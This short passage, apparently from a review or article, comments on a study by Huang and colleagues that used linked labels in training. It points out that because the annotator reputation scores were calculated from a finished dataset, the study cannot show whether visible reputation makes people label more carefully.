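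The study shows that a developer can use linked labels in training. It doesn't show whether people label more carefully when they have a visible reputation to protect, because Huang and colleagues calculated the scores from a finished dataset, long after the annotators could have improved them.
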